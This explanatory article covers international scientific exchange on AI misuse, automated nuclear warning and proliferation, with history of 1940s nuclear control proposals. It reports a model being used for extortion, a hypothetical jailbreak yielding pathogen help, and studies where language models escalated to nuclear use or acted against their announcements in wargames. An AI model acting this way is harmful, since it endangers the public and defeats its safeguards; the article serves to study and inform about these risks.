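# International scientific exchange on the misuse of dangerous technologies, including AI and nuclear

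## What scientific exchange about dangerous technology means

Scientific exchange about dangerous technology is the sharing of technical knowledge across borders about technologies that could cause harm on a mass scale. Physicists, seismologists, biologists and, more recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken part, as government delegates or as private individuals. They may want to measure a danger, agree on how to detect it, check another country's claims about itself, or warn one another when something has gone wrong. A *scientific exchange platform* is any standing arrangement through which experts from several countries do this, which includes an annual conference but not a single one.

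Participants in these exchanges often work for rivals, and their knowledge can help cause harm as well as prevent it. Most of the field's vocabulary describes this problem.

### Misuse, dual use and over-empowered automation

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a technology by a person, group or state to cause serious harm. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that cybercriminals had used its model Claude for large-scale data theft and extortion. The model selected which data to steal, set ransom amounts and generated the threatening notes. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts the case. It defines misuse slightly more narrowly, as a use that the technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful.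 The broader definition also covers a state that develops a pathogen in order to release it, which the narrower one excludes because the state is using its creation as intended.

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish misuse from accidental risk and structural risk. Accidental risk arises when an intended use has harmful effects that nobody wanted. Structural risk arises when the general advance of AI disrupts economies or political systems without any single actor being responsible.

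A technology is *dual-use* when it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, the drone maker DJI opposes any weaponization of its products, but armies have flown them on a massive scale in Ukraine. The term began in the 1990s at the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it to say that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had civilian purposes. Export-control officials now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses, while writers on technology and society apply it to any well-meant invention with a harmful second use, including political manipulation.

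Nearly everything is dual-use under the broadest definition, and the SIPRI study acknowledges this by mentioning machetes and pick-up trucks. It gives three reasons for treating AI as a greater concern than such everyday items: AI lowers the skill that some attacks require, lets an attacker work at a much larger scale, and may open new ways of doing harm. As an example of the third, it cites an experiment in which researchers showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules.

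*Over-empowered automation* is a system that is competent at a narrow task but has authority over decisions beyond its tested reliability. It can cause harm even if nobody intends any. For example, a program might merge sensor readings and flag possible missile launches. If an analyst reviews its alerts, a false alarm only wastes some of the analyst's time, but if a government gives the same program, with the same accuracy, control over launching its own missiles, a false alarm could start a war.

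The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, places nuclear uses of AI on a spectrum of risk. Participants saw less risk in AI for research and development and potentially extreme risk in AI that supports decisions, with the possibility of a fully automated launch authority at the far end. One panelist argued that the time human channels take in a crisis leaves room for diplomacy, and that faster machines would remove that time.

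### Nuclear proliferation and verification

*Nuclear proliferation* is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the material and knowledge to make them, to more states or groups. Five states had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. SIPRI now counts nine nuclear-armed states, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

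The main legal barrier to more countries acquiring nuclear weapons is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. The five early nuclear powers promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them. The other parties promise not to acquire any and to place all their nuclear material under inspection. The treaty also aims to promote disarmament and cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. Its review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed text, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest failure to a deadlock over Iran.

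Article III of the NPT gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, the job of checking, as the agency explains, that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear energy from peaceful uses to explosives. The IAEA, which is not a party to the treaty, also helps its member states obtain nuclear technology for medicine, agriculture and power.

Checking of this kind is called *verification*, which means establishing, by technical means or inspection, that a party is doing what it declared or promised. The IAEA calls its version *safeguards*, and an agency brochure compares the core of it to a bank audit. An inspector compares a facility's books with what the state has reported, then confirms that the material is physically there. Because an audit of declared stocks could miss an undeclared one, inspectors also swipe surfaces for dust, in which a laboratory can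 find traces of undeclared separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA, a core group of over 275 inspectors does this work, and its field activities total more than 14,000 days.

Inspectors need access to nuclear sites, and even good instruments cannot replace a government's consent to their use. American and Israeli forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and no IAEA inspector has seen them since, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The same article, which relays a November 2026 Associated Press report, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at about 972 pounds (440 kilograms). Bomb-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, and the Bushehr power plant uses uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. The agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant,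 at Isfahan. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports Iran's position that talks on resuming inspections cannot go ahead while the United States threatens to attack.

### Information hazards, tacit knowledge and managed access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Several of the types it distinguishes recur whenever scientists discuss a weapon. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea alone can also be hazardous. Once people knew that a fission bomb was possible, a competent group could start working out the details. Even facts already in print can pose an attention hazard. An attacker has to search through a huge number of possible ways of doing damage,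 and public discussion of the most potent ones narrows that search, so prior publication is a weaker defense of disclosure than it sounds.

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that documents do not fully convey. Even with a complete and correct written procedure for growing a delicate cell culture, a newcomer may fail until a colleague demonstrates it at the bench. A leaked document may therefore be less useful to a would-be attacker than its contents suggest. The need for tacit knowledge also limits honest exchange, since two countries that share only papers may be unable to reproduce each other's work.

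*Managed access* means giving sensitive information only to vetted users, with more vetting for more dangerous material. An archive of pathogen research might open its summaries to everyone, its full datasets to registered laboratories, and a few methods only to named people it has checked. Any such scheme depends on its users' discretion. The IAEA's November 2026 report on Iran was confidential to member states, a much cruder restriction than graded vetting, and the Associated Press had seen it by the day it went out.

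### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 brings together private experts with no direct government involvement. Track 1.5 includes both officials and private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that runs such meetings, cites as an example of Track 1.5 a dialogue between China and the United States on nuclear strategy, which two research organizations took turns hosting from 2004 to 2019. As an example of Track 2, it cites the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of unofficial discussions that governments later took over.

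Burgess and Burgess (2010), in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, warn that "Track 1.5" can also mean officials who use informal methods, or private people whom officials have authorized as go-betweens. NTI's definition is more convenient for scientific meetings because it depends only on who attends.

Unofficial talks can continue when official relations are frozen, and people who do not speak for a state can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. However, they cannot promise anything. Burgess and Burgess point out that they also need governments to leave them some space, because a refused visa is enough to end a meeting, and in a hostile climate a participant may be accused of treason on returning home. Even a successful process can wear out if too many organizers seek out the same few people, who end up repeating themselves to one another and see nothing change.

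### Five kinds of platform

The track tells who is talking. What passes between them is a separate matter, and on that basis platforms fall into five kinds.

- An assessment panel trades in judgments about published evidence. Its members read the research, weigh it and state how confident they are; the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a recent example. Nobody has to bring a secret, so membership can be wide, but the members can assess only what others have chosen to publish.
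- In a monitoring group, experts exchange methods and measurements. They design a way of detecting something, such as an underground explosion, and then run trials to find out how often it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.
- Unofficial talks carry views, worries and proposals. Much of their value lies in learning how the other side reasons, which makes their effect hard to document.
- Joint laboratory work passes on skill, including the tacit kind, because people from different countries handle the same equipment. It also exposes the most, since a visitor sees how the host works as well as what the host has agreed to show.
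- A channel for incidents or restricted data delivers particular facts to particular recipients, quickly or under conditions. The Federation of American Scientists lists incident reporting among its options for AI in nuclear systems, to connect government, AI developers, national laboratories and military operators. Between states the design is similar and the trust scarcer.

In practice, institutions combine these activities. The IAEA runs a monitoring system and also sends samples to a network of 25 laboratories outside its own, so that its findings do not depend on one set of instruments.

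### Openness against security

A hypothetical case shows most clearly the tension in all of these arrangements. Researchers testing an AI model find a way to word requests that gets past its safeguards and produces real help with a dangerous pathogen. They must then decide whom to tell.

If people who find a way to trick an AI model tell no one, every other model with the same weakness stays open to the same trick. The plainest argument for sharing is that other developers can repair a flaw only once they know of it. Policymakers and AI developers also each lack knowledge that the other has, which does damage more slowly. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable complained that policymakers do not know current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers do not know nuclear operations well enough to foresee how their systems would behave there.

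Trust is another reason to share the test. If the researchers' company announces that it has closed the hole, a rival government has no reason to believe this and may suspect the company of hiding a capability. With the test, that government can check for itself. Nuclear safeguards serve the same purpose by letting a country rely on inspectors' findings instead of its neighbor's word.

The wording that lets a defender test a model also lets an attacker abuse one. If researchers cut the exact wording and publish only the general method, a skilled reader may be able to fill in the rest. If they publish only the fact that they are worried about pathogens, an attacker still learns where to look. Bostrom concludes that as defenders get better at focusing on their worst vulnerabilities, their conclusions may become more useful to an adversary.

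Besides showing whether the hole is closed, the test lets the rival government infer what the company knows how to detect, and perhaps how far ahead the company is. This second worry is about competition between states rather than misuse by criminals or terrorists. States may withhold a fact that would make everyone safer because sharing it would also give up a lead, and outsiders can't easily tell such a refusal from one motivated by concern about misuse.

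Concealing information can also be hazardous, because an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the information is valuable. Bostrom classified the harms that information can do but expressly left aside how they compare with its benefits, so his catalog does not settle whether to share or conceal it.

The balance probably differs between technologies. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, and only a few peaceful nuclear activities involve material that a state could divert, so controlling that material limits the harm from a leaked idea. The roundtable's participants thought a wide variety of actors could misuse AI systems more easily than fissile material, even with safeguards in place. If they are right, a leaked fact about AI may be easier to turn into actual harm than a leaked fact about weapons physics.

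### Four questions for comparing cases

Few exchanges are wholly open or wholly closed. Organizers choose what to release and to whom, and four questions bring those choices out.

Scientific exchanges differ in what participants share and what they hold back. A test result, the method behind it and the raw data carry different risks, and a platform can do well while accepting only one of them.

Exchanges about dangerous technology differ in who can take part. A small group can discuss more sensitive material, but the people it excludes have no reason to believe its conclusions, and they may be the people whose conduct matters most.

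Participants in a scientific exchange have very different grounds for confidence in one another's claims depending on whether they inspected a site, repeated a measurement, compared published studies or simply took a colleague's word.

The hardest question to answer about an exchange is what changed as a result, because treaties and policies have many causes and the organizers of a dialogue are seldom neutral about its influence. NTI credits its own meetings with increasing the focus on nuclear risk reduction in official NPT discussions. That may well be true, but a change in what diplomats discuss is weaker evidence than a changed rule, a working monitoring station, or an inspector admitted to a previously closed site.

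## Why AI misuse, over-empowered automation and nuclear proliferation are ranked among the gravest threats

A threat can rank high because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and these three rank high for different reasons. AI misuse could involve a very large number of people, most of whom would fail. Over-empowered automation involves a few systems and could cause harm without anyone intending it. Nuclear proliferation involves a handful of governments, most of which would need years to build a bomb.

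### AI misuse

The case for ranking AI misuse so high has three premises:

1. Some people and groups want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of skill stops most of them, because much of the written knowledge is already public.
3. AI models can supply some of the missing skill to anyone who asks, and their safeguards do not stop everyone.

If all three hold, better models will let more attackers succeed. A single successful attack with a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen, could kill millions.

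Researchers can test by experiment whether AI supplies the skill people lack to cause mass harm, though they can't test how many people want to cause it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's effect on skill with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.

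The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed them, so there was no meaningful difference. AI came closest to a clear effect in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of its users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. AI users also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

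The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Novices may not have known enough to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video shows someone doing the work.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Developers have since released more capable models, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask again. On the other hand, the organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real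 attacker would have to obtain these and might fail, for instance because a DNA supplier screens its orders.

Multiplying a 5 percent success rate by 1.4 gives only 7 percent, but even that modest improvement could matter if many people try. AI users in the trial started more of the tasks, which hints that AI may encourage people to begin as well as help them finish. But a trial with law-abiding students cannot measure whether AI would encourage anyone to begin building a weapon.

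Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so the difficulty of such work does not protect against them. Criminals already use AI to attack at scale, as in the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Extortion is still far from causing mass casualties, and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. The argument about misuse therefore rests on actual cases for cybercrime and mainly on a forecast for biological weapons.

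### Over-empowered automation

The argument about automation starts from three premises:

1. Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening.
2. People have kept such reports from leading to war by checking them against other information.
3. Governments that fear a surprise attack have reasons to hand more of this checking to machines, which are faster.

It follows that a system that is right nearly all the time could start a nuclear war that nobody wants.

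High accuracy gives less protection than one might expect, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in a thousand, while the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. Most alarms from any warning system for a very rare event will be false unless its false alarms are even rarer than the event.

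On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites that would have detected real missiles, and those sites had detected none.

On 3 June 1980, American command posts received missile warnings, but the numbers kept changing and differed between posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers dismissed the warnings. The headquarters that sent them routinely tested its communication lines with messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty computer chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

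On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he had doubts about the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

The three faults were in the data, a chip and a sensor, so no single repair would have prevented them all. In every case, someone had a second source of information that did not share the fault, and was free to believe it. A program can also compare sources, and do it faster, but only if its designers foresaw the kind of failure that occurs, and few designers would think to prepare for twos appearing in place of zeros.

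These cases also make human judgment look better than it is, because historians can study only the false alarms that did not lead to nuclear war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) makes a similar point about the norm against using nuclear weapons, which looks strong partly because every crisis available for study ended without their use.

Keeping a person in charge is not a complete remedy because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. People may act on a wrong alert, or they may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. A long record of correct output makes both mistakes more likely, because checking has rarely found an error. Petrov had reason to distrust his system because it was new, but an officer whose system had been right for twenty years might have believed the alert.

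*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise does not limit how much of a commander's information and advice may come from a machine.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

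Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, were used in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases the simulation had replaced the model's choice with a more severe one, as it occasionally did to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but rarely in games without one. It lost every game without a deadline that it played against other models.

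Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation when they used multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers and making threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same crisis question agreeing only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

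The language of a model's reasoning can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In a version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write all reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

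All three experiments tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's experiment, launched in at least 93 percent of its runs in Touchent's, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to crisis questions from Jensen and colleagues. The different tasks probably explain most of the variation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and guaranteed victory if they launched, whereas Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions had no winner and listed "no escalation" among five ordinary options.

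None of these figures is an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. None of the experiments put human players in the same situations, so they cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. They also used general-purpose models, while the clearest examples of over-empowered automation are narrow systems such as missile-warning software. The experiments do show that a model's advice can depend on details that no commander would consider relevant, which is a good reason not to give it authority. The false alarms are still the stronger evidence, because they involved real officers and weapons.

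### Nuclear proliferation

The argument about proliferation also has three premises:

1. Every additional nuclear-armed state creates new rivalries in which a nuclear war could start, and another stock of weapons that could be lost or stolen.
2. Political restraint and the fear of detection have held the number of such states to nine.
3. Both are weakening, because arms control is breaking down and new technology may make a weapons program easier to hide.

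More states may then decide to build the bomb. Each would need its own warning systems and procedures, and even a cautious government can receive a false warning. The false alarms are therefore a problem for some political scientists' argument that proliferation would not be dangerous because nuclear weapons make governments cautious.

Three NPT review conferences in a row have failed, which is one sign that political restraint is weakening. The treaties that limited existing arsenals have fared worse. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each could also inspect the other's facilities up to 18 times a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic halted these inspections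 in 2020 and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. Both countries then had to rely largely on their own intelligence, years before the limits themselves ended.

New START expired in February 2026. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported in September that this left no nuclear arms control treaty in force between the United States and Russia. The two countries hold about 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads.

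Moscow offered to keep the old limits for a time. Washington did not accept and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China considers such talks premature because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân*, which relays the Russian broadcaster RT, adds that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

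The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026), reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Even if the account is accurate, such a statement does not limit weapons or provide for inspections.

### The race between hiding and detecting

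Whether a government tries to build a nuclear bomb depends partly on whether it expects to go undetected. If the risk of discovery is high, it may stop just short of a weapon and maintain its expertise through a civilian energy program, but it may start a secret weapons program if that risk falls.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) treats nuclear proliferation as a race between technologies that ease it and technologies that help detect it. AI contributes to both. It may stand in for specialists who are hard to recruit, and computer simulation can replace some tests that outsiders might notice. AI also helps analysts search satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret program.

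Companies improve general-purpose AI continuously because customers pay for it, whether or not it also helps a weapons designer. But detection of secret weapons programs depends on governments and international agencies, which have tended to improve it in jumps after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the 1991 discovery of a secret Iraqi nuclear program that they had largely missed.

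Allison and Herzog turn the race into a simple model. They score the ability to hide a program at 20 and the ability to detect one at 50, both for 2025. Subtracting the detection score from the hiding score gives what they call the Relative Advantage Index (RAI), which therefore starts at −30. The chance of detecting a secret program depends on this gap:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

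The 0.10 means that even the best-hidden program has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. When the detection and hiding scores are close, a small change in either one greatly changes the chance of discovery. That chance is about 89 percent if detection leads by 5 points, 55 percent if the scores are equal, and 21 percent if hiding leads by 5 points.

In the model, some state starts a secret program once every 20 years on average. The expected number of undetected attempts is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over a decade. In the mildest scenario, the hiding score doubles about every three years at first, then its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of material. Detection improves by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. Hiding overtakes detection after a little more than six years.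 The expected number of undetected attempts over the decade is 0.17, which corresponds to a 16 percent chance of at least one.

Allison and Herzog compare this with a crash program that greatly improves detection three times, in the first, third and sixth years. They also consider opportunism, where states make up to four times as many attempts once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

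| AI progress (initial doubling time of the hiding score) | Ordinary detection | Crash program | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Crash program, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (3 years) | 0.17 | about 0 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| Disruptive (about 2 years) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Early investment in detection removes nearly all the risk if AI progresses slowly. If progress is very fast, the investment hardly helps unless states are opportunistic, and even then it leaves 0.90 expected attempts, or about a 59 percent chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude that, with such fast progress, governments would also have to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

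The scores are assumptions rather than measurements, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast. The model also reduces a political decision, which depends on alliances and rivalries, to a single rate.

I would put more weight on a different problem, 

which is that the growth rates come from computer chips and from AI models in general. The model assumes that the ability to hide a weapons program grows at the same pace. The trial with novices is a reason for doubt, since models that did very well on written biology tests gave only modest help at the bench. Another objection, which Allison and Herzog discuss, is that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programs. They answer that AI differs from specialized equipment because it is already in commercial use everywhere, so most states will have people who know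 how to work with it. That may be right about the software, but software does not supply fissile material, and better image analysis will not open the Iranian sites that are closed to IAEA inspectors.

### How AI connects the three threats

AI could make both misuse and proliferation easier by replacing scarce experts. It might help a state more than a lone attacker, because a state can employ trained people who notice when a model is wrong. Novices' poor results with AI are therefore less reassuring about what governments could do with it.

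Detection software can itself become over-empowered automation if a government treats its alerts as proof and bombs the sites it flags. Secret weapons programs are rare, so when software searches satellite images for them, most of its alerts will be false, as they are with missile-warning systems.

The end of inspections adds to the pressure for automation. A country that can no longer count its rival's missiles may plan for the worst, including a surprise attack, and so want faster warnings. Misuse could then set off the accident if an attacker broke into a warning system and fed it false data. The 1979 alarm showed that false data can look convincing even when nobody intends to deceive.

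### How AI experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent ranking, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79 percent of the experts completed all of them.

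Experts estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

The experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities and a 21.0 percent chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies take no new measures. Concentration of power followed at 18.0 percent. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, the estimates for the first two risks fell to 12 percent each. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert for their three greatest concerns, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk.

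The survey thus supports a high rank for AI misuse, but it provides much less evidence about the other two threats. Its closest category to over-empowered automation, overreliance and unsafe use, ranked 20th of 24 in severity, although it was eighth among the experts' concerns. That category covers everyday uses of AI as well as military ones, so its average may not reflect a small number of extremely dangerous cases. Nuclear proliferation had no category of its own, although the weapons category included nuclear weapons developed with the help of AI.

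The percentages may not represent expert opinion in general, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and 79 percent of the sample came from Europe or North America. The percentages are also harder to interpret because the definition of catastrophe covers very different outcomes. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, and so would an event that killed a million people.

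### Disputes over the ranking

Some researchers think losing control of advanced AI is a greater danger than any deliberate misuse of it. A human attacker has limited abilities and can make mistakes, while a highly capable system with its own goals might resist every attempt to correct it. Safeguards against misuse also rely on the system doing what its developers intend.

The survey does not settle this disagreement. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, at about 17 percent without new measures and 9 percent with them. Both figures are lower than those for weapons and cyberattacks, but the 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks without new measures runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, so the gap is uncertain. Both camps can cite the top category, dangerous capabilities, because it covers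 harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks like misalignment, which have no historical record.

Skeptics of catastrophic misuse can point to the novices' results, the absence so far of any mass-casualty attack that depended on AI, and research on forecasting. *Superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at some 800 million deaths rather than one million.

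The skeptics are probably right that the survey's percentages are too high to take literally. But a danger can deserve attention even if its probability is below 20 percent. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths, for example, amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

Pandemics and climate change have a strong claim to equal rank. COVID-19 killed more than a million people within a year of its appearance, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Climate change is already under way and requires no attacker or malfunction. The survey results cannot be used to compare these dangers with AI, because AI risks were ranked only against one another. The 12 percent figure for environmental harm, even with new measures, refers to damage caused by AI itself, such as through its use of energy and resources.

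The record so far makes it hard to justify ranking AI misuse above pandemics. The two overlap, since someone could use AI to help engineer a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Climate change differs more in the kind of scientific cooperation it needs, because researchers can publish temperature records without helping anyone do harm.

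## Secrecy and openness in nuclear science, 1945 to 1957

In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, but many of its scientists did not expect that to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, had warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the underlying science with every country and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had gone further that summer and urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such ideas became official American policy within two years.

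In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. The first task on its list was to extend the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations. To prepare an American proposal, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. They worked almost exclusively on the proposal for seven weeks, and it became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

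### Why inspectors would not be enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started from, which was to ban atomic bombs, let every country develop atomic power, and send inspectors to catch violators.

Their main reason was that most of the steps toward building a power station are also steps toward building a bomb. A country needs uranium for both, and a reactor that produces heat can also produce plutonium. An inspector at a national plant would therefore have to judge what its owners meant to do with a product they were allowed to make.

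Inspection that thorough would take many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that enriches uranium by diffusion. Besides checking accounts and instruments, inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The IAEA now covers the whole world with a core group of inspectors about the same size, though they have better instruments and do not try to follow individual scientists.

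The consultants also doubted that able people would want to be inspectors. A good physicist would not choose a career of auditing other physicists, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching. They might not recognize a plant that worked on an unfamiliar principle. Any country that suspected its neighbor of cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret program.

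### An authority that owned the dangerous work

Barnard and colleagues proposed transferring all dangerous nuclear activities from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the plants that produced material for bombs.

| Reserved for the Authority | Open to nations, largely under license |
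|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making plutonium and separating it from reactor fuel | Power reactors with specially treated fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

Under this system, any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal, so nobody would have to prove what its owner planned to do with the ore. The mine's existence would be enough to warn other countries. Inspections would continue, but inspectors would mostly look for things that should not be there.

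The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable. It is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that rich deposits occurred only in special conditions. If people could also have got atomic energy from clay or iron, as some feared at the time, controlling uranium would not have been enough.

The consultants proposed to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, because no international guard could stop a determined government from seizing those on its territory. If one did, its rivals could take over the plants and stockpiles on their own territory, so it would gain no lasting advantage.

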